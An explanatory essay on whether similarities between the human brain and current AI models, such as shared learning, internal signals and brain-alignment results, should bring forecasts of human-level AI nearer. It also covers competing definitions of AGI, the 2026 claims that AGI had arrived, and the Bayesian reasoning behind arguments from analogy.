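# Whether Resemblances Between Human Thinking and Current AI Mean That Human-Level AI Is Closer

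## What is being compared, and what counts as human-level AI?

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence (AI) will match human thinking sometimes rest on a comparison with the brain. Brains and current AI models are both large networks of simple units that learn. Some of the signals inside them match, and both seem to combine fast automatic processing with slow step-by-step thought. Some forecasters expect human-level AI sooner because of these resemblances. Others call the resemblances superficial, or argue that they add no information for anyone who already knows how well the models perform. The dispute mixes the question of whether a resemblance is real with the question of whether it should change forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. These forecasts, called timelines, are given as probabilities by year or as a median year.

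Part of the resemblance comes from AI's origins in a model of the brain. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts accidentally laid the foundation for AI in 1943 while trying to describe the human nervous system. They treated each brain cell as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that a network of such cells could perform simple calculations with true and false statements. This model drastically simplified the neuron, and engineers later built networks out of units of roughly this kind.

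### The brain

A human brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing signals. A neuron collects input from other neurons, and when enough arrives within a short time, the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold. The cell then fires, sending a spike (an electrical pulse lasting about a millisecond) down a long output fibre. The fibre ends in synapses, the junctions with other cells, and a neuron commonly has thousands of them. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. A neuron's spikes are all about the same size, so the information lies mainly in when and how often they occur.

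The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, holds about 16 billion of these neurons, and perception, language and planning depend heavily on it. Its regions are partly specialised, and connections run between them in both directions. An early visual area, for example, sends signals to later areas and gets signals back, so activity circulates instead of passing through once. Older structures beneath the cortex have other functions; the hippocampus, for instance, is necessary for forming new memories of events.

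The brain learns largely by changing the strength of its synapses. It does this throughout life, while it is in use, and neuroscientists still do not know what rule governs the changes across the whole brain.

### The transformer

The transformer is the type of neural network used in current language models. A program first cuts the text into tokens, units about as long as a word or part of a word, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, a model whose design OpenAI published in 2020, has 96 layers and vectors of 12,288 numbers.

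Each layer performs two operations. The first, attention, lets every position in the text draw on earlier ones. The layer computes a "query" vector q for the current position, and a "key" vector k and a "value" vector v for that position and each earlier one. Position j gets a weight proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where d is the number of entries in each query or key vector. The layer scales these weights to sum to one, multiplies each value vector by its weight, and adds up the results. In "the trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the position of "it" can draw heavily on "trophy" and only a little on "the". The second operation is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

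After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Each run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one token. Unlike in the cortex, nothing flows back from later layers to earlier ones within a forward pass. The only loop is through the text. Many current models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the answer, and later forward passes take it as input.

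Training sets the model's weights, which are the adjustable numbers inside its layers. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if p was one half and about 4.6 if p was one in a hundred. The backpropagation algorithm calculates which small change to each weight would lower the penalty, and the training program makes those changes, over and over. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, people, other models or automatic checks score them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The weights stay fixed when the model is in ordinary use after training.

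Outsiders cannot check whether this description fits the newest commercial systems. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman declined to discuss the size or architecture of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Detailed comparisons with the brain therefore rely on models whose internals researchers can inspect.

### Three levels at which two systems can be alike

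The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing a system that processes information: what it computes, what procedure it uses, and what physical material carries out that procedure (*Vision*, 1982).

Two children can add 47 and 38 in different ways. One adds 7 and 8, writes 5, carries 1, then adds 4, 3 and 1. A younger child starts at 47 and counts up 38 times. Both reach 85, and they would agree on every other pair of whole numbers if they made no mistakes, so they are the same on Marr's top level. They differ on the middle level, and this shows in their timing and their mistakes. For two six-digit numbers, the first method takes six short steps and the second takes hundreds of thousands. Forgetting a carry makes the answer wrong by ten or a hundred, while a slip in counting usually makes it wrong by one or two. The bottom level is the physical system that carries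 out the procedure, which for either method could be a brain, an abacus or a chip.

Two systems that follow exactly the same procedure must give the same answers, but systems that give the same answers may follow different procedures, as the children show. Sharing a material implies almost nothing about procedure or answers, since the same chip can run a chess program or payroll software. Brains and AI models only ever match in part, so even a real similarity in procedure is at most evidence of similar performance.

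Claims that the two are alike come in five kinds:

- internal signals: whether activity inside a model predicts the activity that scanners or electrodes record in a brain given the same sentence or picture;
- working parts: whether a model has counterparts to the components that psychologists find in human thought, such as a short-term memory;
- order of computation: how much happens side by side, and how much must wait for an earlier result;
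- way of learning: how much experience each needs, of what sort, and whether learning continues in use;
- hardware: how neurons and chips compare in speed, energy and amount of computation.

Hardware belongs to Marr's bottom level, and the other four belong mostly to the middle one. Learning fits only loosely, because one can describe the learning process at all three levels. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, belong to the top level. The forecasting dispute is about whether facts from the lower two levels help predict progress at the top.

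### What "human-level" requires

"Human-level AI" here means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Forecasters also use three related terms, and a date predicted for one does not apply to the others.

The most common term for human-level AI is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, traces it to a small group of researchers who worked through the lean years of the 1990s and wanted the field to aim again at real thinking machines. Its meaning has since shifted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that people now confuse generality with level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but narrow. The first large language models were barely articulate, but people could ask them to do almost anything, so Agüera y Arcas holds that AGI arrived with them. He and Peter Norvig made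 this case in a 2023 essay.

Agüera y Arcas treats language as the gateway to every other ability. But Musser points out that people with brain damage can lose language and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas accepts this and replies that language models are different because their language and reasoning are not cleanly separated. Joscha Bach, another of the term's pioneers, sets a different standard. He says a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person, would have read far less and would learn better.

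Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* examines two definitions that OpenAI has used. The company's charter describes autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Elsewhere, OpenAI has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the charter's wording because what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She also asks which humans the second definition means, what the systems must be smarter at, and with which tools. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, paraphrases OpenAI's old definition with "all" economically valuable work where the charter has "most". The difference matters because AI could easily take longer to outperform humans at the last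 few kinds of work than at the rest.

In their surveys of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Unlike a definition based on "intellectual work", this one covers physical work and sets a condition on cost. The definition is met once this is feasible, even if no one adopts the machines.

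In 2016, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition is based on effects instead of abilities, so it involves no comparison with a person. A system with large gaps in its abilities could qualify if it sped up science enough. Even a system that equalled people at everything could fail to qualify for years if law or expense kept it out of use.

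### The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

On 3 September 2026, as OpenAI released Astra, Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI and that users could decide for themselves, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He added, in Forlini's account, that it had come in bits and pieces, not in the one big moment he had once predicted. In the interview with Stratechery, recorded before the release, he had called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI would cross "most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one. Days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived", as Revell (2026) reported on 8 September in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

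Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted, and both had a commercial interest in the claim. Huang's post also promoted the Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained the model. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* reported that he had announced AGI before and had recently called the term effectively meaningless. Information Age reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term", though he conceded that it was "sort of" here or at least close. The claim could still be true, but outsiders have no stated standard to check it against.

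Critics objected for different reasons. According to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing sceptic, complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and thought Astra met one or two of the ten points in his own definition. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was very confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Johnson's objection is more fundamental, since she denies that anyone can make the judgement without a stable definition. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose test of unfamiliar puzzle games OpenAI had cited, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

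Whether Astra counts as generally intelligent depends on how uneven the definition allows a system's abilities to be. AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work through a command line. The society also distinguishes what one system can do from what a company's systems can do collectively. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but the proof came from a stronger internal model, not from Astra.

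By November the debate had moved on to newer systems. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* defined AGI as AI that equals most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. This definition excludes physical work, dealings with other people and most whole jobs. In informal testing, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI by this standard. From a single request, it turned a small keyboard into a games console with six games, but it was still well below human ability in parts of many tasks.

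Elon Musk went further on 22 November, declaring that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, had arrived. An Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers open since the nineteenth century, which he had completed with Claude. Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*. The AI researcher Yann LeCun answered that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, a skill that most 17-year-olds pick up in 20 hours of practice. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had 17 years of training first, NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* reported. The objection is fair, and it shows how much a comparison with people depends on when one starts counting their training.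 But LeCun's example still counts against Musk's claim under any definition that includes physical skill.

### How the definition changes the date

Two forecasters could agree about every technical fact and still give median dates decades apart because they define human-level AI differently. By Agüera y Arcas's definition, AGI already exists, so no discovery about the brain could bring it closer. By Brockman's, it arrives now, give or take one model release. The computer-task definition leaves a gap that a forecaster might try to estimate by extrapolating from test results. High-level machine intelligence also depends on robots and prices, and transformative AI depends on what people do with the technology.

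If abilities arrive unevenly, in Brockman's "bits and pieces", then "time to human-level AI" has no single value until someone specifies what share of tasks counts, which people the AI is compared with, and whether one system must do all the tasks. For example, a model could do "most" intellectual work years before it could do "nearly all" of it.

The definition also determines what role a resemblance can play. Bach includes one aspect of human thought, learning from little data, in his definition of AGI, and requires AGI to do it better than humans. Progress towards human efficiency in learning is therefore progress towards AGI by his definition, and a forecaster who also treated it as separate evidence that AGI is near would be counting it twice. Brockman, by contrast, defines AGI only at Marr's top level. When his Stratechery interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that learns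 continuously, he replied that whether the system stores memory in its weights or in written notes, and even whether it is a transformer, are "details", as long as it learns and adapts as one would expect. Someone who adopts this definition can still use facts about brains to guess how soon such a system will come, but has to show why those facts would predict performance.

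## How could a resemblance change a forecast?

The argument from resemblance, written out in full, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The brain shows that a physical system can have general intelligence.
2. Current AI shares some feature, F, with the brain.
3. F produces the brain's intelligence, or a large part of it.
4. Whatever AI still lacks is small or easy to add.
5. So human-level AI is nearer than one would otherwise have thought.

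"Otherwise" here means in a forecast made with all the same information except the resemblance. Much of the dispute is about what that forecast already includes.

Almost everyone accepts premise 1, apart from people who think intelligence depends on something non-physical. It doesn't help predict when human-level AI will arrive, since it was as true in 1850 as it is now. Critics who call the resemblances superficial reject premise 2. They think F is one description of two different things, as when "learns from experience" covers both a child's changing synapses and backpropagation over large amounts of text. Others grant that AI has F but reject premise 3. A transformer with random weights has the same layers and attention operation as a trained one, yet it produces gibberish, so those features cannot be enough for intelligence. Someone who thinks AI lacks a large ingredient, such as learning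 from little data, rejects premise 4. Other critics could accept all four premises without changing their forecasts, because they already know the models' test results and the resemblance only helps to explain them.

### Which similarities count

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), an argument from analogy starts with known similarities between two things and concludes that a further feature of the first, or something like it, also belongs to the second. Here the first is the brain, the second is current AI, and the feature is the ability to do nearly all intellectual work. The conclusion can be false even when the similarities are real. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on an axis, and that several have moons. He concluded that it was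 "not unreasonable" to think they had inhabitants.

In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in a table with one column for each system. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns, such as the Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations hold within a column, such as a causal link between having a moon and supporting life. Reid had several horizontal relations but no evidence for the vertical one. In the argument about AI, premise 2 states a horizontal relation and premise 3 a vertical one, so a match between brain recordings and a model's internal activity supports only premise 2. To support premise 3, researchers have to test a single system, for example by disabling F and seeing whether the ability disappears.

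*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy as the same system of relations holding across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. By this definition, an analogy between a brain and a model depends on whether their parts affect one another in corresponding ways, and it hardly matters that neurons are living cells and a model's units are numbers.

Hesse also sorted the items in an analogy into three groups, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as brains and AI both learning by adjusting the strength of many connections. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as a model's weights staying fixed in ordinary use. The neutral analogy consists of what is still unsettled, including whether current methods can reach human-level performance. A long list of known similarities does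 not settle the neutral items. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded early with hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

John Stuart Mill held that every resemblance not known to be irrelevant adds some probability to the conclusion of an analogy. If he was right, no one can simply dismiss a resemblance between brains and AI, and the dispute is about how much probability it adds.

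### How far the odds should move

Let H be the hypothesis that human-level AI arrives within ten years, and E the discovery that AI shares feature F with the brain. Bayes' rule, in odds form, is:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = P(H) / P(not-H) × P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)

The odds that a hypothesis is true after seeing the evidence equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

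Suppose a forecaster gives H a 50% probability, or odds of 1 to 1. She thinks the resemblance had a probability of 0.90 if H is true and 0.75 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 1 and the probability becomes 1.2/2.2, or about 55%. The shift is small because 0.75 is already high, since people who build networks to do human tasks might well end up with F even if human-level AI is decades away. To turn the new probability into a date, she also has to assume how the chance of arrival varies over time. If it is the same each year until human-level AI arrives, her median moves from ten years away to about 8.8.

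Now suppose that her 50% already accounts for how well the models perform. Models that score this highly would probably have F whether or not H is true, so her two figures become 0.90 and 0.88. The ratio is 1.02, the probability rises to about 51%, and the median moves by about two months. If the two figures were equal, performance would screen off the resemblance, meaning that once she knew how well the models performed, learning of the resemblance would not change her forecast.

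A running coach faces the same situation. Long legs are some reason to expect a runner to be fast, but they add almost nothing once the coach has seen the runner's times for the season. Age is still informative at that point, because a 17-year-old and a 35-year-old with identical times have different prospects.

Screening off fails for AI when a resemblance is informative in the way that age is. Test scores measure how good models are now and how fast they have improved, but a forecast also depends on whether the improvement will continue. Suppose two models have equal scores, but one learns new tasks while in use, as people do, and the other needs engineers to collect fresh training data for each task. Progress with the second could stall when the data runs out, and past scores might not reveal that risk. Say the forecaster gives H a probability of 50% after seeing the scores. If she thinks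 the chance of finding this human-like way of learning, given those scores, is 90% if H is true and 60% if H is false, then finding it would raise her probability for H to 60%. Tests also cover only some abilities, and a resemblance might be informative about the others. Anyone who wants to use F to shorten a forecast that already includes performance therefore has to say what F makes possible later that the scores do not yet show.

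### Why resemblances are easy to overcount

Networks resemble brains partly because people copied brains. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two early schools of AI, one that used logic and one that used statistics and viewed itself as "idealized, holistic neuroscience". If a designer put F into a network on purpose, F would be there whether human-level AI was near or far, so the likelihood ratio is close to one. A feature that no one designed and that appears during training is better evidence, because it suggests that the task favours solutions with F. The success of brain-inspired networks over logic-based programs is also evidence, but a forecaster who knows how well the networks perform has already counted it.

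Some resemblances come from the names that researchers give to parts of their programs. The computer scientist Drew McDermott attacked this habit in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). He argued that a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until he proves otherwise. McDermott thought that such a researcher would mislead himself most of all, and advised him to call the loop "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding. McDermott called these names "wishful mnemonics", a term that Melanie Mitchell later adopted, as *wishful mnemonics* (2023) recounts. She listed their lure among the fallacies in her paper *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*.

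The "attention" operation in a transformer computes a weighted average of vectors. If it were called "weighted averaging", few readers would assume that it works like a person following one voice in a noisy room. It might still work that way in some respects, but someone would have to show that it does.

Selective reporting also makes resemblances look like stronger evidence than they are. Suppose researchers make 20 comparisons between a model and the brain, each with a one-in-five chance of matching by luck. They should expect four matches, and the chance of at least one is about 99%. People who hear only about the matches will almost always hear of some, even if they are all luck, so they need to know how many comparisons the researchers tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related danger, in which an unproductive analogy becomes entrenched and researchers start to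 produce data that fit it. Critics who collect only differences make the same mistake and understate the resemblance.

These errors grow when a forecaster combines several resemblances. Multiplying the likelihood ratios of five resemblances, each 1.2, gives about 2.5, which would raise a probability of 50% to 71%. The multiplication is valid only if the five are independent of one another both if H is true and if H is false. If all five exist because engineers copied the same idea from neuroscience, the last four add very little evidence to the first.

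### The first-step fallacy

Premise 4 has failed before. Researchers in the early decades of AI wrote programs that manipulated symbols by rules, and came to believe they had simulated the essential process of human thought. Fully intelligent machines then seemed only a short step away, according to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*. *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012) traces this fallacy through the field's history. It consists of treating an early success as a promise, or even a guarantee, of complete success later.

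Early AI researchers became overconfident whether or not they imitated human thinking. A review of Dreyfus's book in The New York Review of Books describes two approaches of the time. Cognitive simulation borrowed the methods and short cuts that people use to solve problems, while the other, then called artificial intelligence, aimed to build intelligent machines by any means. Small early successes led to overconfidence in both.

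Dreyfus's point shows only that an early success can't tell us how far there is left to go. It doesn't show that much remains to be done now. Forecasters who extrapolate from years of measured improvement have more evidence than one early success, though it is again evidence of performance rather than of likeness to the brain.

Dreyfus also underestimated what computers could do. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his argument that a computer-controlled robot arm would be too slow for ping-pong. In the 1980s, Russell Andersson built a robot at Bell Laboratories that played the game.

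### Birds, brains and aircraft

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a longer reply to arguments from difference. His *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* sets two imaginary debates side by side, one about AI and one about flying machines in the late 1800s. In both, "Shorty" expects success soon and "Longs" does not.

Shorty says the key variables for AI are the size of the network and how long it trains. The largest networks when Kokotajlo wrote were about a thousandth the size of the human brain. Shorty expects the remaining details to take only a few years once there is enough computing power to train a network as large as a brain for as long as a human lifetime. This kind of milestone, which uses a quantity from biology to estimate how much computation human-level AI needs, is called a biological anchor. For flight, Shorty's key variables are the power and weight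 of engines, and the milestone is an engine with as much power for its weight as bird muscle.

Longs answers that networks learn by backpropagation, while brains probably do not, and that the diagram of neurons and connections may leave out important details, such as other kinds of cell and the chemistry inside neurons. In the matching argument about aircraft, Longs objects that birds flap while machines use propellers and fixed wings, and that the flow of air between feathers may matter. Longs adds that no one knows how birds soar without flapping or how they keep steady, and that evolution needed vast numbers of generations to produce them.

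Kokotajlo suspected that engines' power-to-weight ratio had determined when powered flight arrived, and then had an assistant collect data on historical engines. The ratio rose over time, and powered flight came around when it matched that of bird muscle. He had heard that the Wright brothers succeeded because they studied birds and experimented in wind tunnels. He concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened.

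Kokotajlo gives two reasons why the differences mattered so little. The first is that having plenty of the key variable makes design easier. Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with an engine a hundred times stronger, but many cruder designs would work with such engines, so inventors would find one sooner. Kokotajlo thinks larger networks and longer training similarly make it easier to find a workable AI design.

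The second reason is that evolution would have made human brains just as intricate even if a simple network ten times the size of the brain, trained for ten times as long, were enough for transformative AI. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a much longer childhood would give an animal more time to die before it reproduced. Evolution would favour a small, efficient organ with many built-in instincts. Much of the intricacy may also serve to make people want what helps them reproduce, without adding to their abilities. The brain's complexity is therefore about as probable if transformative AI is near as if it is far away, so the likelihood ratio is close to one.

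Kokotajlo therefore objects to arguments of this form: the brain has property X, X seems important, no one can build X, and evolution took a long time to produce it, so AI is far off. He says that a critic must also show that AI probably needs X and that engineers will not find X soon after they have the necessary size and training time. The essay *Why Brains Beat AI* cites the brain's complexity, plasticity and social learning to dispute Kokotajlo's prediction that AI companies might set off a dangerous cascade by 2027. By his standard, the essay would have to show both things for each of the three properties.

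Kokotajlo gives an example of an argument that could pass these tests, based on data efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. The argument is that transformative AI probably needs data efficiency because tasks such as running a company or designing new chips offer little experience to learn from. A slow learner would make expensive mistakes, and the world might change before it became competent. Researchers have sought data efficiency for decades. Larger networks do learn from less data, but if the trend continues, they might still need more than people do even when they are several orders of magnitude larger than today's. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but was not persuaded. He had not checked its claims, and he suspected that someone in 1895 could have argued as plausibly that energy efficiency and flight control were obstacles to building aircraft. Aircraft did not need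 to be as efficient as birds, and controlling them turned out not to be so hard.

### Why flight is a favourable comparison

Kokotajlo himself says that flight is only weak evidence for early dates, and that he would like to see a study of other machines with an obvious counterpart in biology. Without such a study, the conclusion depends heavily on which example is chosen. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release energy for billions of years, but decades of work on reactors have produced no commercial power station. Living cells show that tiny self-copying machines are possible, but engineers still cannot build general-purpose ones. With flight, people also know in hindsight that the attempt succeeded and which variable to plot.

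Even for flight, engine power was not enough. In 1903 Samuel Langley's aircraft had an engine about four times as powerful as the Wrights' and roughly the same weight. It fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights flew. This fits Kokotajlo's claim about the decade, but it also shows that someone had to work out how to control the aircraft. Otto Lilienthal and others had already flown gliders, so much of the remaining work was adding an engine and learning to steer. The forecasters disagree about whether AI is at a similar stage.

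Flight may also be an easier problem than intelligence. It evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once. Extra engine power can make up for a poor wing, but it is less obvious that extra computation can make up for not understanding thought. Kokotajlo replies that researchers can use computation to search for better designs as well as to enlarge existing ones. However, one of his own examples shows the limits of brute force. He imagined a crude craft with very powerful rotors and a low centre of gravity to steady it, but later acknowledged that the low centre of gravity would not help.

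The definition of success matters even more. An aircraft had to fly, but it did not have to perch on a branch, feed itself or repair its own wings, and no aircraft matches a bird at everything birds do. Kokotajlo's conclusion is about transformative AI, which need not equal people at every task. His comparison fits that goal better than it fits AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. That broader goal includes some of the properties on a critic's list, such as the ability to pick up an unfamiliar job from a few examples.

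### When a difference brings the date nearer

Unlike the researchers who tried to copy the brain in the 1960s, Marvin Minsky wanted to build intelligent machines "without any prejudice toward making the system simple, biological, or humanoid", according to a passage from Dreyfus's book quoted in The New York Review of Books. He thought working systems might have to come first, even ones built from improvised parts, and that experience with them would lead to more economical designs.

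If a machine matches people at a hard task by a very different procedure, the brain's procedure is not the only one that works. More routes to human-level AI make it more likely that one of them succeeds soon. For example, if a brain-like route has a 30% chance of reaching human-level AI within ten years, and a second, independent route has the same chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7, or 51%. The gain is smaller if one obstacle, such as a shortage of chips, could block both. A machine that is unlike the brain but bad at the task does not raise the probability.

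A resemblance can also support a later forecast. If every capable model turned out to match the brain in finer and finer detail, this would suggest that few designs work. A forecaster who thought the brain's remaining features were hard to copy would then have reason to expect human-level AI later.

So a similarity or a difference can support an earlier date, but a forecaster cannot treat both finding and not finding the same feature as evidence for one. In the first illustration above, finding F raised the probability from 50% to 55%. The probability of not finding F was 0.10 if H is true and 0.25 if it is false, so failing to find it would have to lower the forecast to about 29%.

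## Do the insides of language models match brain activity?

Brain alignment is how accurately activity inside a model predicts activity in a person's brain when both receive the same text. High alignment would support premise 2 of the argument from resemblance, but its implications for timelines would depend on what causes it and whether it increases as models become more capable.

### How the test works

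In *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, Parra (2025) used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) data recorded while six adults read 243 simple sentences. fMRI measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The scans produced about 200,000 readings per sentence, one for each small cube of brain tissue, or voxel. Parra kept the most reliable voxels in areas involved in language, then ran the same sentences through 19 language models and saved their activations, the numbers that each layer computes.

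The next step was a linear regression, a formula that predicts each voxel's reading as a weighted sum of a layer's activations. If x is the list of activations for one sentence and y is the voxel's reading, the regression finds the weights w that minimise

Σ(y − w·x)² + λ‖w‖²

The first term adds up the squared errors over the sentences used for fitting. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. Parra fitted the weights on four fifths of the sentences, or about 194, while a single layer can supply a thousand activations per sentence. With so many weights, a formula without the penalty could reproduce every reading exactly, including the noise, and then fail on a new sentence. The score is therefore the correlation between predicted and recorded readings on the remaining fifth of the sentences, averaged over voxels.

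No model could reach a correlation of 1, because the readings also vary with heartbeat, small movements and stray thoughts. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the highest correlation a perfect model could reach, and divide each model's raw correlation by it. They often estimate the ceiling by testing how well other participants' responses predict one person's. Parra's ceiling was 0.32 and the best model scored 0.65 after this division, so its raw correlation was about 0.21. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation explained, so this model explained about 4% of the variation in the readings, while a perfect model could have explained roughly 10%.

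The regression gives the activations whatever weights best predict the voxel's response. A high score therefore means that the model contains the information needed to predict that response, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This can be true even if no unit in the model behaves like a neuron.

When an experiment produces too few recordings to fit a regression, researchers often use representational similarity analysis. They make a table of how differently the brain responds to each pair of items, make the same table for the model, and correlate the two. The tables match if, for instance, "dog" and "wolf" produce similar activity in both systems while "dog" and "invoice" produce different activity in both.

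### Matches in listening and reading

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) made the approach prominent by comparing 43 language models with brain recordings. According to *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition* (Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues, 2025), GPT-2, a small predecessor of GPT-3, predicted the recordings best and came close to the noise ceiling (the best score possible given the noise in the data) on three datasets. Models that predicted the next word better also tended to predict the recordings better.

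A year later, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients as they listened to a podcast. The patients had electrodes on the surface of their brains for medical reasons. The recordings contained information about a word shortly before the speaker said it, and the brain's response afterwards depended on how surprising the word was. Both results suggest that the brain continually predicts upcoming words, as language models do.

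The same group then asked whether the steps come in the same order in the model and the brain. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, found that deeper layers of the model best match later brain activity. Early layers fit the first response to a word, and deep layers fit activity a fraction of a second later.

*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more models. Three participants each listened to 10 hours of audiobooks while sensors outside the head recorded the brain's magnetic fields, which track activity far more quickly than blood oxygen does. For nine layers of each model, the researchers measured how long after the start of a word the layer's match with brain activity peaked. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a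 layer's depth and the time of its peak was 0.99. It was 0.85 for the largest version of GPT-2, and untrained models did not show the pattern.

The correlation of 0.99 describes only the order of the peaks, so nine layers could peak in perfect sequence even if each predicted the brain poorly. One might also expect this order from any system that has to recognise a word before working out what it means in context. But the order is not automatic, since models that read a whole passage at once, including later words, matched the brain about as well overall, while their layers followed its timing much less closely.

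### How simple features raise the scores

fMRI signals change slowly, so consecutive sentences tend to produce similar measurements whatever their meaning. If researchers split sentences at random into fitting and test sets, most test sentences will have neighbours from the same passage in the fitting set. A model can then score well just by encoding which passage a sentence belongs to.

Feghhi and colleagues (2024), in *What are large language models mapping to in the brain?*, found this problem in the datasets that Schrimpf's group used. With random splits, a trivial feature that encoded only how close together in time the sentences came predicted the brain better than the language models did. When the researchers kept neighbouring sentences together, much of the remaining score came from sentence length, sentence position in the passage, and word vectors that are the same in every context.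 The models' sensitivity to context, the main difference between a transformer and a dictionary of word vectors, added only a little.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) confirmed in *From Language to Cognition* that the split between training and test data matters. On a dataset covering 24 topics, holding out whole topics halved the trained models' raw scores. On this stricter test, networks with random weights still scored about half as high as trained ones. Feghhi and colleagues traced the score of untrained models to sentence length and position. Much of what looked like a deep resemblance in 2021 therefore did not depend on training.

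Some of the match survives these objections. Trained models still score about twice as high as untrained ones when researchers hold out whole topics for testing, and AlKhamissi and colleagues found that a trained model's regression score falls when it receives random tokens instead of the text. Parra tested transformers trained to fill gaps in protein sequences and found no match with brain activity. This suggests that exposure to language matters, but the protein models may also have lacked a usable way to represent English words. Even an untrained language model gives each word its own vector.

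### Matches in other kinds of thinking

Human-level AI requires much more than understanding sentences, so a match during reasoning or invention would be more relevant to forecasts. Recent studies have looked for such a match, but their results are weaker.

*Path to Intelligence* (Ngo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared a language model's activations with brain recordings from a task without language. Patients with electrodes inside their brains pressed a button when they saw a colour change, which came half a second or a second and a half after a target appeared. The researchers rewrote each trial as text, with a label such as "start", "cue" or "button" for every hundredth of a second, and gave it to the model with a few examples. They reported that a linear formula could map the model's activations onto the recordings. But the first part of their formula is a neural network with several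 layers and no penalty on large weights, which makes the mapping flexible enough to produce a match by itself.

One of their results shows how weak the evidence is. They compared the moments when human and model activity best distinguished the short delays from the long ones. In two one-second windows, these moments fell within 250 milliseconds of each other in 50% and 42% of samples, compared with about 44% for moments picked at random. In an earlier half-second window, the figure was 85%, compared with 75% by chance.

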